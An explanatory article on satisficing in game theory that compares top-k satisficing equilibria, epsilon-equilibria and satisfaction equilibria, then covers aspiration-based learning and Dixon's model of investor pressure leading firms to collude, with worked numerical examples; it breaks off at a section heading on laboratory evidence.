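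Suppose both players ask for 10. Each could get 11 by asking for 5, but every other request would pay less than 10, so asking for 10 ranks second. When *k* is 2, (10, 10) is the only satisficing equilibrium. A level-*k* player who starts by expecting a request for 10 asks for 5 after one step of reasoning, 2 after two and 1 after three. Whatever the starting guess, a player who takes two or more steps asks for 5 or less. The two theories therefore predict requests at opposite ends of the range.

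Allowing second-best replies can still leave few possible outcomes. If two players ranked their ten options at random, each would have a 2 in 10 chance of playing a top-two reply in any given profile, so about 4 of the 100 profiles would qualify on average. The 11–20 game has three such profiles, the Halving game has one, and the testing game has 14, which is unusually many.

With many players, even a very weak requirement can exclude most profiles. Suppose 20 players each have ten options, rank them at random, and require only that their action not be the worst reply to the others' actions. The chance that a given profile meets this requirement for all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

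### Better or worse than Nash?

In the testing game, each firm earns 11 in the best satisficing equilibrium and 2 in the Nash equilibrium. But satisficing can also make everyone worse off. Suppose two suppliers make parts for the same product, and each chooses a quality grade of 1, 2 or 3. Each earns the sum of the two grades. Grade 3 is always the best reply, so in the Nash equilibrium both choose it and earn 6 each. When *k* is 2, both choosing grade 2 is also a satisficing equilibrium, and they earn only 4 each.

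Every pure Nash equilibrium is also a satisficing equilibrium. So if a game has a pure Nash equilibrium, its best satisficing equilibrium is at least as good as its best pure Nash equilibrium, and its worst is at least as bad as its worst pure Nash equilibrium. We can't tell from the definition which satisficing equilibrium to expect. For example, two firms that are each content with a second-best action might test for 11 weeks or for 2 weeks.

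In a February 2025 version of their paper, Pradelski and Tarbush proved that satisficing equilibrium is the only solution that meets three conditions. First, someone choosing alone must be able to take any of their top *k* options. Second, if a profile is a solution, it must remain one for the remaining players when some players' actions are fixed. Third, if a profile passes this test for every smaller group, it must be a solution for the whole group. Adding a rule that picks out only the best satisficing equilibrium would therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

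A rule that selected only (11, 11) in the testing game would violate the last condition. At (5, 5), each firm's choice is acceptable given the other's, so (5, 5) has to be a solution too. A theorist needs information from outside the definition to predict which equilibrium the players will reach. For example, Kaushik Basu suggested that players in the Traveler's Dilemma may regard only large numbers as reasonable, in which case their choices should be close to the top of the range.

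### Why the options must come in degrees

Games in which competitors have only two options, such as advertising or not, or racing or showing restraint, leave no room for this kind of satisficing. Setting *k* to 1 gives Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 2 makes every profile a satisficing equilibrium, because the worse option still ranks second. As Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding the Worst*, avoiding the worst reply in such games is the same as choosing the best one. A model must let two developers choose among several speeds to show whether they might settle for a good enough pace.

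Whether a profile qualifies then depends on how finely the options are divided. The profile (11, 11) qualifies when *k* is 2 only because the firms count in whole weeks. If they could choose half weeks, testing for 10.5, 10 or 9.5 weeks would each give a higher payoff than testing for 11, which would rank fourth. If they counted in days, it would rank 14th. In both cases, a fixed *k* of 2 would exclude the profile, even though the firms would be just as willing to settle.

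A standard stated as a share of the options is less sensitive to how finely the options are divided. Counting in weeks, half weeks and days gives each firm 10, 19 and 64 options, and in all three cases testing for 11 weeks is among the best quarter. Barberà and colleagues allow *k* to vary with the set of options in this way. The size of the share still has to be chosen. Pradelski and Tarbush take each player's *k* as given and consider explaining where it comes from an important task for future work.

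## What changes if good enough means a payoff threshold?

A top-*k* standard counts how many better options a player passes up but doesn't measure how much better they are. Researchers have also defined "good enough" as being close to the best available payoff, as meeting a fixed requirement, or as having benefits that justify the costs. Applying any of these three definitions takes more information than a ranking of results, and they can lead to opposite predictions for the same game.

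### Close to the best payoff

In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount, epsilon (ε), by switching alone. In symbols, for every player *i* and every action x open to that player:

u<sub>i</sub>(x, **a**<sub>−i</sub>) − u<sub>i</sub>(**a**) ≤ ε

Here u<sub>i</sub> is player *i*'s payoff. When ε is 0, this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

In the testing game, a firm at (11, 11) can gain at most 1, by cutting its testing to 10 weeks and earning 12 instead of 11. The profile is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium when ε is at least 1, and so is every other profile in which both firms test for the same number of weeks. The profile (2, 3), which is a satisficing equilibrium when *k* is 2, is an epsilon-equilibrium only when ε is at least 2, because the firm that tests for 3 weeks gets 0 and could get 2 by matching its rival.

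Dividing the options more finely makes little difference under a payoff threshold. The most that either firm can gain at (11, 11) is 1.5 if the firms count in half weeks and about 1.86 if they count in days. The gain never reaches 2, although the rank of testing for 11 weeks falls from second when they count in weeks to 14th when they count in days. However, using a threshold requires a theorist to measure payoffs, not just rank them.

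A small tolerance for lower payoffs can have a large effect when firms compete repeatedly. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) models an industry in which firms choose how much to produce in each of a known number of periods, and the price depends on their total output. If all the firms optimise, a cartel normally unravels from the last period back to the first. Radner found that firms willing to accept slightly less than their best reply would earn can sustain a cartel for any given length of time, provided the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms.

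To see why, suppose the two firms in the advertising game will compete for 100 years, judge a plan by its average yearly payoff, and punish cheating as before, by advertising every year from then on. A firm that cheats gains 2 that year but loses 2 in every later year, so a firm gains overall by cheating only in the last year. The most it can gain is 2 in total, or 0.02 a year, so any firm with an ε of at least 0.02 will keep to the plan. If the firms plan not to advertise for only the first 30 years, the most either can gain by cheating is again 2, so a cartel of that length is also an epsilon-equilibrium.

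Radner also found that if there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome. One reason is that cheating pays better in a large cartel. Suppose production is free, the price falls in a straight line as output rises, and the firms share the cartel's profit equally. In a cartel of two, a firm that cheats in the last year earns 12.5% more that year than its usual share. With ten firms it earns about three times its share, and with 100 about 25 times. If the industry lasts 20 years, cheating once raises a firm's average income by less than 1% with two firms and by about 10% with ten, but more than doubles it with 100.

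The cartel can survive for most of the century even if firms reconsider as the end approaches. A gain of 2 looks small only when a firm spreads it over all 100 years, so in the last year, when the firm can earn 8 instead of 6, it may change its mind. Suppose each firm always averages over the years still to come and has an ε of 0.1. The two advertisers can then hold back for the first 81 years and advertise for the last 19. A firm that cheats in year 81 gains 2 over the 20 years that remain, or 0.1 a year, which is not enough to tempt it.

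### A fixed requirement

The computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Brahim Chaib-draa introduced the term "satisfaction equilibrium" in 2006 to describe players who try actions, see only their own payoffs and stop changing once they are satisfied. Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues applied the idea to radio devices that need only a minimum quality of service in *Satisfaction Equilibrium* (2010), and developed the theory further in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (2011).

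Let f<sub>i</sub>(**a**<sub>−i</sub>) be the set of actions that satisfy player *i*, given what the others do. An action profile **a** is a satisfaction equilibrium if, for every player *i*:

a<sub>i</sub> ∈ f<sub>i</sub>(**a**<sub>−i</sub>)

If player *i* requires a payoff of at least Γ<sub>i</sub>, the set is:

f<sub>i</sub>(**a**<sub>−i</sub>) = {x ∈ A<sub>i</sub> : u<sub>i</sub>(x, **a**<sub>−i</sub>) ≥ Γ<sub>i</sub>}

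In the testing game, if each firm requires a payoff of at least 6, then 18 profiles are satisfaction equilibria. One is (9, 11), where the firms test for 9 and 11 weeks and earn 11 and 7. The firm that earns 7 could earn 10 by testing for 8 weeks, but it doesn't look for a better option because 7 meets its requirement. If each firm requires a payoff of at least 11, only (11, 11) is a satisfaction equilibrium.

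A Nash equilibrium may not meet a payoff threshold, although it always counts as a satisficing equilibrium and as an epsilon-equilibrium. If each firm requires a payoff of 3, the Nash equilibrium (2, 2) leaves both dissatisfied, and neither can reach 3 by changing only its own strategy.

A requirement is not equivalent to an ordinary payoff of 1 if the player meets it and 0 if not, because with those payoffs (2, 2) would still be a Nash equilibrium, with both firms stuck at 0. Perlaza and colleagues point out that the Nash equilibria of such a game can leave players unsatisfied even when another profile would satisfy everyone.

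The main example has two transmitters that share a radio frequency. Each needs a data rate of at least 1.5 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, which requires a signal about 1.8 times as strong as the noise and interference combined. A transmitter can raise its rate by using more power, but this interferes with the other. Under the example's signal conditions, many pairs of power levels meet both transmitters' requirements. If the transmitters instead maximise performance subject to the same requirement, the only equilibrium has one transmitting at full power and the other switched off.

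To search for a satisfactory setting, each device only needs to detect whether its current one is good enough. If it is, the device keeps it, and otherwise it picks another at random. In simulations, about 80% of successful searches took fewer than 20 changes.

But the search failed in about 30% of runs. One transmitter could meet its requirement at full power whatever the other did, but its full power made the other's requirement impossible to meet. Once it happened to choose full power, it was satisfied and never changed its power level. Perlaza and colleagues suggest that a satisfied transmitter could try something else when others stay dissatisfied for a long time, but it would need information about them.

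Sometimes no strategy profile meets every player's requirement. If both firms in the testing game require a payoff of 12, they can never be satisfied together, because a firm earns 12 only when it tests for 10 weeks and its rival tests for 11. Choosing at random does not create a satisfaction equilibrium, because the definition requires every player to be satisfied with certainty.

A weaker version, the epsilon-satisfaction equilibrium, requires only that each player be satisfied with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so ε is a probability of falling short rather than an amount of payoff. If each firm tosses a coin to choose between 10 and 11 weeks, each reaches its threshold of 12 a quarter of the time, so ε is 0.75. Such an equilibrium exists for some ε below 1 whenever each player would be satisfied in at least one profile, even if the profiles differ between players.

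Goonewardena and colleagues widened the definition in 2017 to let players stay dissatisfied if no action of their own would satisfy them. This makes (2, 2) an equilibrium again for firms that require 3. It is a plausible outcome only if dissatisfied firms give up, because firms that keep trying new test lengths will move away from it.

Fixed requirements can also help players cooperate over time, as Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi show in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*. In a version of their example with simple numbers, Ann can take 10 and end the game, leaving Beth with nothing, or pass the turn to Beth. Beth then collects 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on for as long as she keeps the turn. When she passes it back, Ann receives 100, halved once for every round Beth kept it.

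If Beth maximises, she never hands back the turn, because each extra round adds to her payoff, though by less each time. Ann foresees this and takes the 10. But if Beth needs only 1.75, she can stop after three rounds. Ann then gets 12.50, and both do better than if Beth maximised.

A single threshold describes a player's preferences crudely because it treats every payoff above it as equally good. Rajasekaran and colleagues therefore also consider players who have several thresholds and try to meet as many as possible. With closely spaced thresholds, an equilibrium of this kind guarantees an epsilon-equilibrium in the original game, but they left open whether the reverse is true.

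Setting a payoff threshold can also make a game easier to solve. In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) studied two-player games in which later rewards count for less. Their method for checking whether a player can reach a threshold is faster than finding the best payoff. It works when each step of delay divides a reward's value by a whole number, such as two.

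### Benefits that justify the costs

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard argued in *Satisficing Equilibria* (2002) that fixed payoff requirements are arbitrary. If a requirement is too low, the player gives up payoff needlessly, and if it is too high, no option meets it. To set it well, the player may first have to find the best option, which is the work that satisficing was meant to avoid.

Their alternative is to compare each option's benefits with its own costs. Despite the paper's title, this is a different concept from Pradelski and Tarbush's satisficing equilibrium. A player divides one unit of benefit among the options, according to how well each achieves the goal, and one unit of cost, according to how much each uses up. Option *u* is good enough if:

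p<sub>S</sub>(*u*) ≥ *b* · p<sub>R</sub>(*u*)

Here p<sub>S</sub> is the option's share of the benefit, p<sub>R</sub> is its share of the cost, and *b* sets how heavily costs count. When *b* is 1 or less, at least one option always passes, because the benefit shares and the cost shares each add up to 1, so the benefit share can't be smaller than the cost share for every option. The player also discards an option if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other.

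With several players, the shares apply to combinations of actions, and one player's preferences can depend on the others' preferences as well as their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stirling and colleagues treat a shorter sentence for oneself as the benefit and a longer total sentence for the pair as the cost. Two numbers describe the prisoners' attitudes. Dissociation, *α*, is the share of cost they assign to both keeping quiet. Vulnerability, *β*, is the share they assign to both confessing, and it is high when they are willing to risk a long sentence in the hope of cooperating.

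Suppose *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.3. The two outcomes in which only one prisoner confesses share the remaining cost of 0.6 equally. The theory assumes that prisoners who reject mutual confession favour mutual silence, so mutual silence gets a benefit of 0.3 and mutual confession gets the other 0.7.

| Outcome | Benefit | Cost | Good enough when *b* is 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
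| Both confess | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Only the first confesses | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| Only the second confesses | 0 | 0.3 | No |

As a pair, the prisoners can accept either mutual silence or mutual confession. But when each decides alone, only confessing is good enough. Confessing has a benefit of 0.7 and a cost of 0.6, while keeping quiet has a benefit of 0.3 and a cost of 0.4 (0.1 for mutual silence plus 0.3 for being the only one to keep quiet). An individual finds silence good enough only if *β* is at least (1 + *α*)/3, or about 0.37 here. If *β* is above 0.5, the pair accepts only mutual silence.

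The theory can therefore produce either cooperation or confession, depending on two numbers whose values it does not explain. A conventional game theorist would say that prisoners who mind lengthening each other's sentences have different payoffs, so they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Stirling and colleagues acknowledge that conventional theory counts such motives as part of the payoffs, but they want a model that represents concern for the group directly. They leave open whether people decide as the theory describes.

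### Where the definitions disagree

In the 11–20 game, a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Ranking replies and measuring gains lead to opposite ends of the range:

| Requests | Payoffs | Ranks | Smallest ε that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12 | 31, 12 | 1, 9 | 8 |
| 11, 11 | 11, 11 | 10, 10 | 9 |
| 19, 20 | 39, 20 | 1, 2 | 18 |
| 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 2, 2 | 19 |

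Pradelski and Tarbush note that the game has no pure epsilon-equilibrium until ε reaches 8, and that those that exist below 18 consist of low requests. At (11, 11), both players make their worst possible reply, but neither could gain more than 9 by switching, because nobody can undercut a request for 11. At (20, 20), only one other request would pay more, but it would pay 19 more. Once ε reaches 18, every pair of neighbouring requests qualifies, from (11, 12) to (19, 20), so the concept no longer favours low requests over high ones.

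A fixed payoff requirement can select the same profiles as the ranking. If each player requires 20 shekels, the satisfaction equilibria are (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19), exactly the profiles that qualify when *k* is 2. The disagreement therefore comes from measuring how far a payoff falls short of the best one, because the best payoff is very high when a bonus is available.

In other games, epsilon-equilibrium and top-*k* responses lead to the same outcome. Pradelski and Tarbush designed the Double or Dozen game, in which two players each write a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player gets double that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 12, and the other player gets just the number they wrote. The best replies follow the same cycle as in the 11–20 game, but undercutting at (10, 10) raises a player's payoff only from 20 to 21. The profile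 (10, 10) is the only satisficing equilibrium when *k* is 2, and the only pure epsilon-equilibrium when ε is 1.

The right definition depends on why competitors settle. Epsilon-equilibrium suits firms that ignore small gains because changing course is a nuisance. Satisfaction equilibrium suits a firm with a profit target or a device with a technical specification. Top-*k* responses suit players who overlook a few options, regardless of their payoffs.

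The definitions also differ in how often an equilibrium exists. Pradelski and Tarbush report that only about 63% of games have a pure Nash equilibrium. When there are many players, nearly all games have a satisficing equilibrium in which one player accepts a second-best reply and everyone else optimises. There are exceptions, especially with few players. With two players and ten options each, some games have no satisficing equilibrium even when *k* is 5 for both players, but every game has one when *k* is 6 for both.

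| Concept | What a theorist needs to know | When it fails to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing equilibrium | How each player ranks their replies, and each player's *k* | When every profile gives someone a reply outside their top *k* |
| Pure epsilon-equilibrium | The size of each player's payoffs, and ε | When someone could gain more than ε at every profile, as in the 11–20 game when ε is below 8 |
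| Satisfaction equilibrium | Which actions satisfy each player, given what the others do | When no profile meets everyone's requirement |
| Stirling and colleagues' satisficing | The benefits and costs of each combination of actions, how players' preferences affect one another, and *b* | Possibly when *b* is above 1; otherwise some option always passes, but the group and its members may accept different ones |

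## Can satisficing competitors do better than optimising ones?

To predict which of several good-enough outcomes competitors will reach, a theorist has to specify what dissatisfied firms do and how their standards change with experience. In several models that specify both, players following a crude rule of thumb learn to cooperate in games where optimisers would not.

### Learning from satisfaction

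In aspiration-based learning, a player repeats an action while it pays at least the player's aspiration level, and otherwise experiments with another. The aspiration level follows experience, rising after good payoffs and falling after bad ones. The player does not need to know the rules of the game, or even that there is a rival. Tanabe and Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, use this update rule:

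A<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − h)A<sub>t</sub> + h·r<sub>t</sub>

Here A<sub>t</sub> is the player's aspiration level in round *t*, r<sub>t</sub> is the payoff in that round, and *h* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly aspirations change. If *h* is 0.1, a firm that aspires to 4 and earns 8 will aspire to 4.4 in the next round. In the full model, a disappointing payoff makes a player more likely to switch, while in the simplest version players always switch after a disappointing payoff and never after a satisfactory one.

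Suppose the two firms in the advertising game follow the simple version with an *h* of 0.1. Each earns 6 if neither advertises and 4 if both do. If only one advertises, it earns 8 and its rival earns 1. Both have advertised for years, so their aspirations have settled at 4. Then firm B forgets to book its campaign.

| Round | A | B | Aspirations (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | Who is dissatisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
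| 1 | Advertises | Holds back by mistake | 4, 4 | 8, 1 | B |
| 2 | Advertises | Advertises | 4.40, 3.70 | 4, 4 | A |
| 3 | Holds back | Advertises | 4.36, 3.73 | 1, 8 | A |
| 4 | Advertises | Advertises | 4.02, 4.16 | 4, 4 | Both |
| 5 | Holds back | Holds back | 4.02, 4.14 | 6, 6 | Neither |

B's mistake gives A a windfall, after which a payoff of 4 no longer seems good enough to A. When A tries holding back, B gets a windfall too. By round 4 both firms want more than 4, so they both switch to holding back at the same time and get 6 each. Their aspirations then rise towards 6.

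This works only if aspirations change slowly. Tanabe and Masuda show that the loss from being the only one to cooperate (here 4 − 1), divided by the gain from being the only one to defect (8 − 4), must be less than (1 − *h*)<sup>2</sup>. In the advertising game, this means *h* must be below about 0.13. If *h* is 0.2, the effect of A's windfall on its aspiration has faded enough by round 4 that A is satisfied with 4 again. The firms are then never both dissatisfied with mutual advertising at the same time, and they take turns holding back alone.

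Mutual restraint survives the same kind of mistake. Suppose both firms aspire to earn 6 and A advertises once by accident. A earns 8 and sees no reason to stop, while B earns 1 and starts advertising. In the next round both earn 4, less than they aspire to, so both stop advertising. A has earned 12 over the two rounds, the same as it would have earned without the mistake.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) point out in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games* that this looks like the deliberate punishment that sophisticated players use in repeated games. Yet neither firm intends to punish the other. B advertises because holding back no longer earns it enough profit.

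But the same two players must keep meeting. If A faced a new rival every round, the firm it had hurt would retaliate against someone else, and A could keep profiting from firms that held back. Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied a population of players who meet at random and share one aspiration level. If the players respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, the share who cooperate stays above zero but below half.

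Learners that keep adjusting towards a higher payoff often do worse, even in repeated games. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which such learners frequently ended up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's own model, however, differences in how fast individuals learn can determine whether a population ends in defection or in nearly full cooperation.

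### What the theorems cover

The firms in the example needed a lucky mistake. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, proved a general result for two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In their model, a dissatisfied player switches actions with a probability that depends on how far their payoff fell short of their aspiration, and each player's aspiration occasionally shifts at random by a small amount. If aspirations adjust slowly enough and the random shifts are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, later found that one step of the proof wrongly assumed a technical property of the random process, and they corrected the analysis of where the process settles.

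Pazgal (1998), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, studied games in which one outcome is best for everybody. Players reach that outcome with probability close to one if their initial aspirations are high enough and they make certain kinds of random errors.

The stag hunt shows why starting aspirations matter. A player who races gets 3 whatever the other does, and each player gets 4 if both show restraint. Two players who begin by racing and aspire to 3 or less are satisfied at once and never discover restraint. If they aspire to 3.5, racing disappoints them and they keep experimenting. If both then try restraint in the same round, they get 4 and stay there. Neither has to be 75% confident that the other will show restraint, as an optimiser would. But their aspirations fall while they search, so those aspirations must start high enough to give them time to find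 the better outcome.

*Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) covers two-player games with any finite number of actions. Players keep the same aspirations through a long series of plays, then adjust them towards the average payoff and begin another series. A combination of actions can last only if it gives each player at least the payoff that player could guarantee alone and is either efficient or a "protected" Nash equilibrium.

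*Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (1998) explains protected equilibria, in which a player who switches alone is strictly worse off and cannot hurt the other player. Mutual advertising qualifies because a firm that stops advertising loses 3 and its rival gains 4. Mutual advertising can therefore last, and so can mutual restraint.

Karandikar and colleagues get a more optimistic result because their players' aspirations can change after every round. If A's aspiration had stayed at 4 in the example above despite its windfall, B would have gone back to advertising and both firms would have been content with 4.

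The 2001 theorem greatly narrows the possibilities in the testing game. Accepting a second-best reply allows 14 equilibria, but only four combinations can be lasting results of this learning process:

- **(11, 11)**, which is efficient and pays each firm 11.
- **(10, 11)** and **(11, 10)**, which are also efficient, because any change would cost the firm that earns 12 something.
- **(2, 2)**, the Nash equilibrium, which is protected because a rival that tests longer only helps the other firm.

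Some inefficient equilibria can be upset by a single firm's experiment. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If one firm tries producing more than its Nash equilibrium output, its rival's profit falls. The rival becomes dissatisfied and experiments too, so the equilibrium breaks down. In this kind of competition, the only fixed outputs the firms can settle on permanently are the fully collusive ones.

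Dissatisfaction also has to spread among players for larger groups to escape a bad equilibrium. Chasparis and colleagues proved that, in certain coordination games, any number of players will play the best outcome nearly all the time. One condition is that a player who leaves an inferior equilibrium can set off a chain of departures, each making another player worse off. The stag hunt above fails this condition because a player who races still earns 3 if the other stops racing.

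In a simulation, six devices each chose which of their two neighbours to link to. Each device gained 1 for every other device it could receive information from and lost 1/8 for each link it made. The best arrangement is a ring with one link per device, which gives each device a payoff of 4.875. The devices found this arrangement using only their own payoffs, and their aspirations settled at 4.875.

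These theorems describe the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' aspirations were fixed between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation. When each payoff had a strong effect on the players' habits, nearly all pairs were cooperating after 512 rounds. When the effect was an eighth as strong, players still cooperated only about 37% of the time after more than two million rounds, although in theory they would eventually cooperate permanently.

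Mistakes can also do harm when aspirations are fixed and low. Izquierdo and colleagues tested players who would accept the payoff from mutual defection and who started with a 90% chance of cooperating. Without mistakes, about 70% of pairs settled on cooperation. With occasional mistakes, mutual defection prevailed in the long run, because a single accidental defection could break up cooperation, while mutual defection survived a single accidental act of cooperation.

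### Would competition eliminate satisficers?

Firms that pass up profits might not survive long enough to learn anything. Investors may desert them, a rival may buy them, or they may go bankrupt. Simon answered that a firm with little competition can survive without maximising its profits. Dixon (2000) gave a stronger answer in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, arguing that pressure from investors can itself drive firms to collude.

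Dixon imagined an economy with a very large number of identical markets, each with two firms that always face each other. Investors compare every firm with the economy as a whole, so a firm must earn at least the average profit in the long run. The model has three main assumptions:

- **Equal shares:** The two firms in a market can reach the highest possible total profit in a way that pays them equally. In the advertising game, this means 6 each.
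- **Aspirations tied to the average:** In the long run, each firm aspires to at least the economy's average profit, but never to more than its equal share of the highest total.
- **Open-minded experiments:** A firm that falls short of its aspiration tries something else, and every action has at least some small, fixed chance of being chosen.

Dixon proved that if any share of the markets ever colludes, that share will grow until almost every market colludes. A colluding pair earns the highest average profit any pair can, so both firms always meet their aspirations and never change. In every other market, a firm that falls below the average starts experimenting, and sooner or later some of these experiments lead to collusion. The colluding share therefore never shrinks. In the end no firm earns less than the average, so all firms must earn the same 6 as the colluding ones.

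Suppose that both firms initially hold back in 10% of markets and both advertise in the other 90%. Each firm aspires to the current average, and a dissatisfied firm tosses a coin to choose its next action.

| Round | Neither advertises | One advertises | Both advertise | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 4.20 |
| 1 | 33% | 45% | 23% | 4.88 |
| 2 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 4.93 |
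| 5 | 56% | 24% | 19% | 5.25 |
| 10 | 76% | 14% | 11% | 5.58 |
| 20 | 92% | 4% | 3% | 5.87 |

A lone advertiser earns more than anyone else, but it cannot keep its advantage because its rival earns only 1 and has to change. Investors put pressure on individual firms, but a pair of actions lasts only if it satisfies both firms. The firms don't need to communicate and may even ignore each other.

Dixon's result depends on the comparison with the whole economy. He contrasts it with a 1997 model by Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which firms in a single market copy whichever competitor earns the most. The firm that produces more always earns more than its rivals, so output rises until the market is fully competitive. The level of the standard matters too. Bendor and colleagues note in their 1994 paper that firms satisfied with breaking even also ended up in a competitive equilibrium in a model by Richard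 Nelson and Sidney Winter.

### Who loses when firms cooperate

Dixon also simulated firms that choose how much to produce. Production is free, and the price is 1 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If the firms collude, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8. The simulation started with markets spread equally across 231 possible pairs of outputs, and dissatisfied firms chose a new output at random.

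Early on, more markets settled at the Nash equilibrium than at the collusive outcome, because a profit of 1/9 was still above average. Once the average passed 1/9, firms at the Nash equilibrium became dissatisfied and tried other outputs. Whenever this happened in many markets at once, the average profit fell sharply and then recovered. It eventually approached 1/8, but slowly, because two firms choosing at random from 21 outputs have only a 1 in 441 chance of both choosing 1/4.

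Collusion hurts customers by raising the price from 1/3 to 1/2 and cutting total output from 2/3 to 1/2. By the usual measure, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, customers lose 3.5 times as much as the firms gain. Collusion is therefore efficient only if we count just the firms. Regulators face a similar concern about software that learns to set prices. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* warns that collusion between such programs could cause consumers significant losses.

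Not all cooperation between firms harms outsiders. In the testing game, customers would presumably prefer both firms to test for 11 weeks. The learning process is the same whether or not cooperation harms outsiders, because it depends only on the firms' own payoffs.

### When Dixon's result fails

Collusion does not spread if firms aspire to more profit than they can all earn at once. If every firm wanted to match the most profitable firm in the economy, each would aspire to a profit of 8, and colluding would not satisfy any of them.

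Aspirations can also become too high when they follow the average. Suppose a lone advertiser earned 15 instead of 8. A market with one advertiser would then average 8 per firm, more than the 6 each firm earns when both hold back. As such markets became common, the overall average would rise above 6, and firms in markets where both held back would become dissatisfied. Dixon showed that in a case like this markets never settle down. If dissatisfied firms choose at random, both firms are holding back in only an eighth of markets at any one time.

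A second way to block collusion is for dissatisfied firms to experiment only with best responses. Advertising is always the best response, so a firm that is losing to a lone advertiser starts advertising too, and once both advertise, neither stops. Markets where neither firm advertised at the start stay that way, and all the others end up with both firms advertising. But if firms have even a tiny chance of choosing something other than the best response, collusion prevails again.

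The economy may also get stuck if no market colludes at the start. With the usual payoffs, this can't happen unless every firm is advertising, because a market with one advertiser averages 4.5 and raises the economy's average above 4. But if a firm that holds back alone loses 4 instead of earning 1, a market with one advertiser averages only 2. Without any colluding markets, the economy's average is then never above 4, so firms that earn 4 are satisfied. The only dissatisfied firms are those holding back alone, and they start advertising. Eventually every firm advertises and earns the average, so none is dissatisfied enough to change.

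Collusion is also harder to sustain when one firm in each market is less efficient than the other, because that firm earns less than average even when everyone colludes, and so keeps experimenting. Dixon found that collusion can still spread from most starting points if investors accept a somewhat lower profit from the less efficient firm. He did not analyse markets with more than two firms, markets that differ from one another, or the entry of new competitors, all of which are common in practice.

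The theorem also does not show that a satisficer can beat an optimiser in the same market. Suppose a firm starts with an aspiration of 6, which adjusts with an *h* of 0.1, and faces a rival that always advertises. The firm alternates between holding back and advertising for nine rounds. By then its aspiration has dropped below 4, so it advertises for good. Over the first ten rounds the firm earns 25 and the rival earns 60. But the rival gains nothing by exploiting the firm, because it would also have earned 60 if both had held back, and after those ten rounds it earns 4 a round instead of 6.

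Whether satisficers survive therefore depends on whom they meet and how successful behaviour spreads. Tanabe and Masuda simulated 500 players who each played 200 rounds against every other player and tended to copy the aspirations and learning speeds of those who earned more. Populations that began by defecting evolved to cooperate under a wide range of conditions, but only if players could adjust their aspirations. *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate* (Roy, 2023) pairs a satisficer with a short-sighted optimiser in a game where both prefer the same outcome. The two reach that outcome most of the time if the optimiser sometimes makes small mistakes and the satisficer's aspirations change quickly enough.

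### Aspirations that are too high

Cooperation can last only if it satisfies both players. In the advertising game, two firms with fixed aspirations of 7 will never both be satisfied at once. If they start by holding back, each earns 6 and switches to advertising. Each then earns 4 and switches back. They alternate forever and average 5, although each would earn 6 if both settled for that.

The damage can be greater when dissatisfied players copy others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, placed players on a grid to play against their nearest neighbours. Satisfied players kept their strategy, and dissatisfied ones tended to copy a neighbour who was doing better. With low aspirations, cooperation stayed at a middling level because many defectors were content to exploit their neighbours. With moderate aspirations,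 almost everyone could end up cooperating, even when the temptation to defect was strong. With very high aspirations, players were never satisfied, so they kept copying successful defectors until cooperation collapsed. *Aspiration-Based Partner Switching Boosts Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* also found that moderate aspirations worked best when players could change partners.

High aspirations do less harm if they fall with experience. Suppose two advertisers both aspire to 10, which neither can earn. If their aspirations are fixed, they switch back and forth indefinitely. If their aspirations adjust with an *h* of 0.1, they also switch every round at first, but by the 16th round they aspire to just under 6. They happen to be holding back in that round, so each earns 6, finds it good enough and stops switching.

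## Do people satisfice when they play games?

People who play games for money in a laboratory often depart from Nash equilibrium, but it is much less certain that satisficing is the reason. A player who doesn't choose a best response may have stopped at a good enough option, made a mistake, misjudged the opponent or cared about the opponent's payoff. Experimenters usually record only the choices, which are rarely enough to tell these explanations apart.

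### High claims and small bonuses

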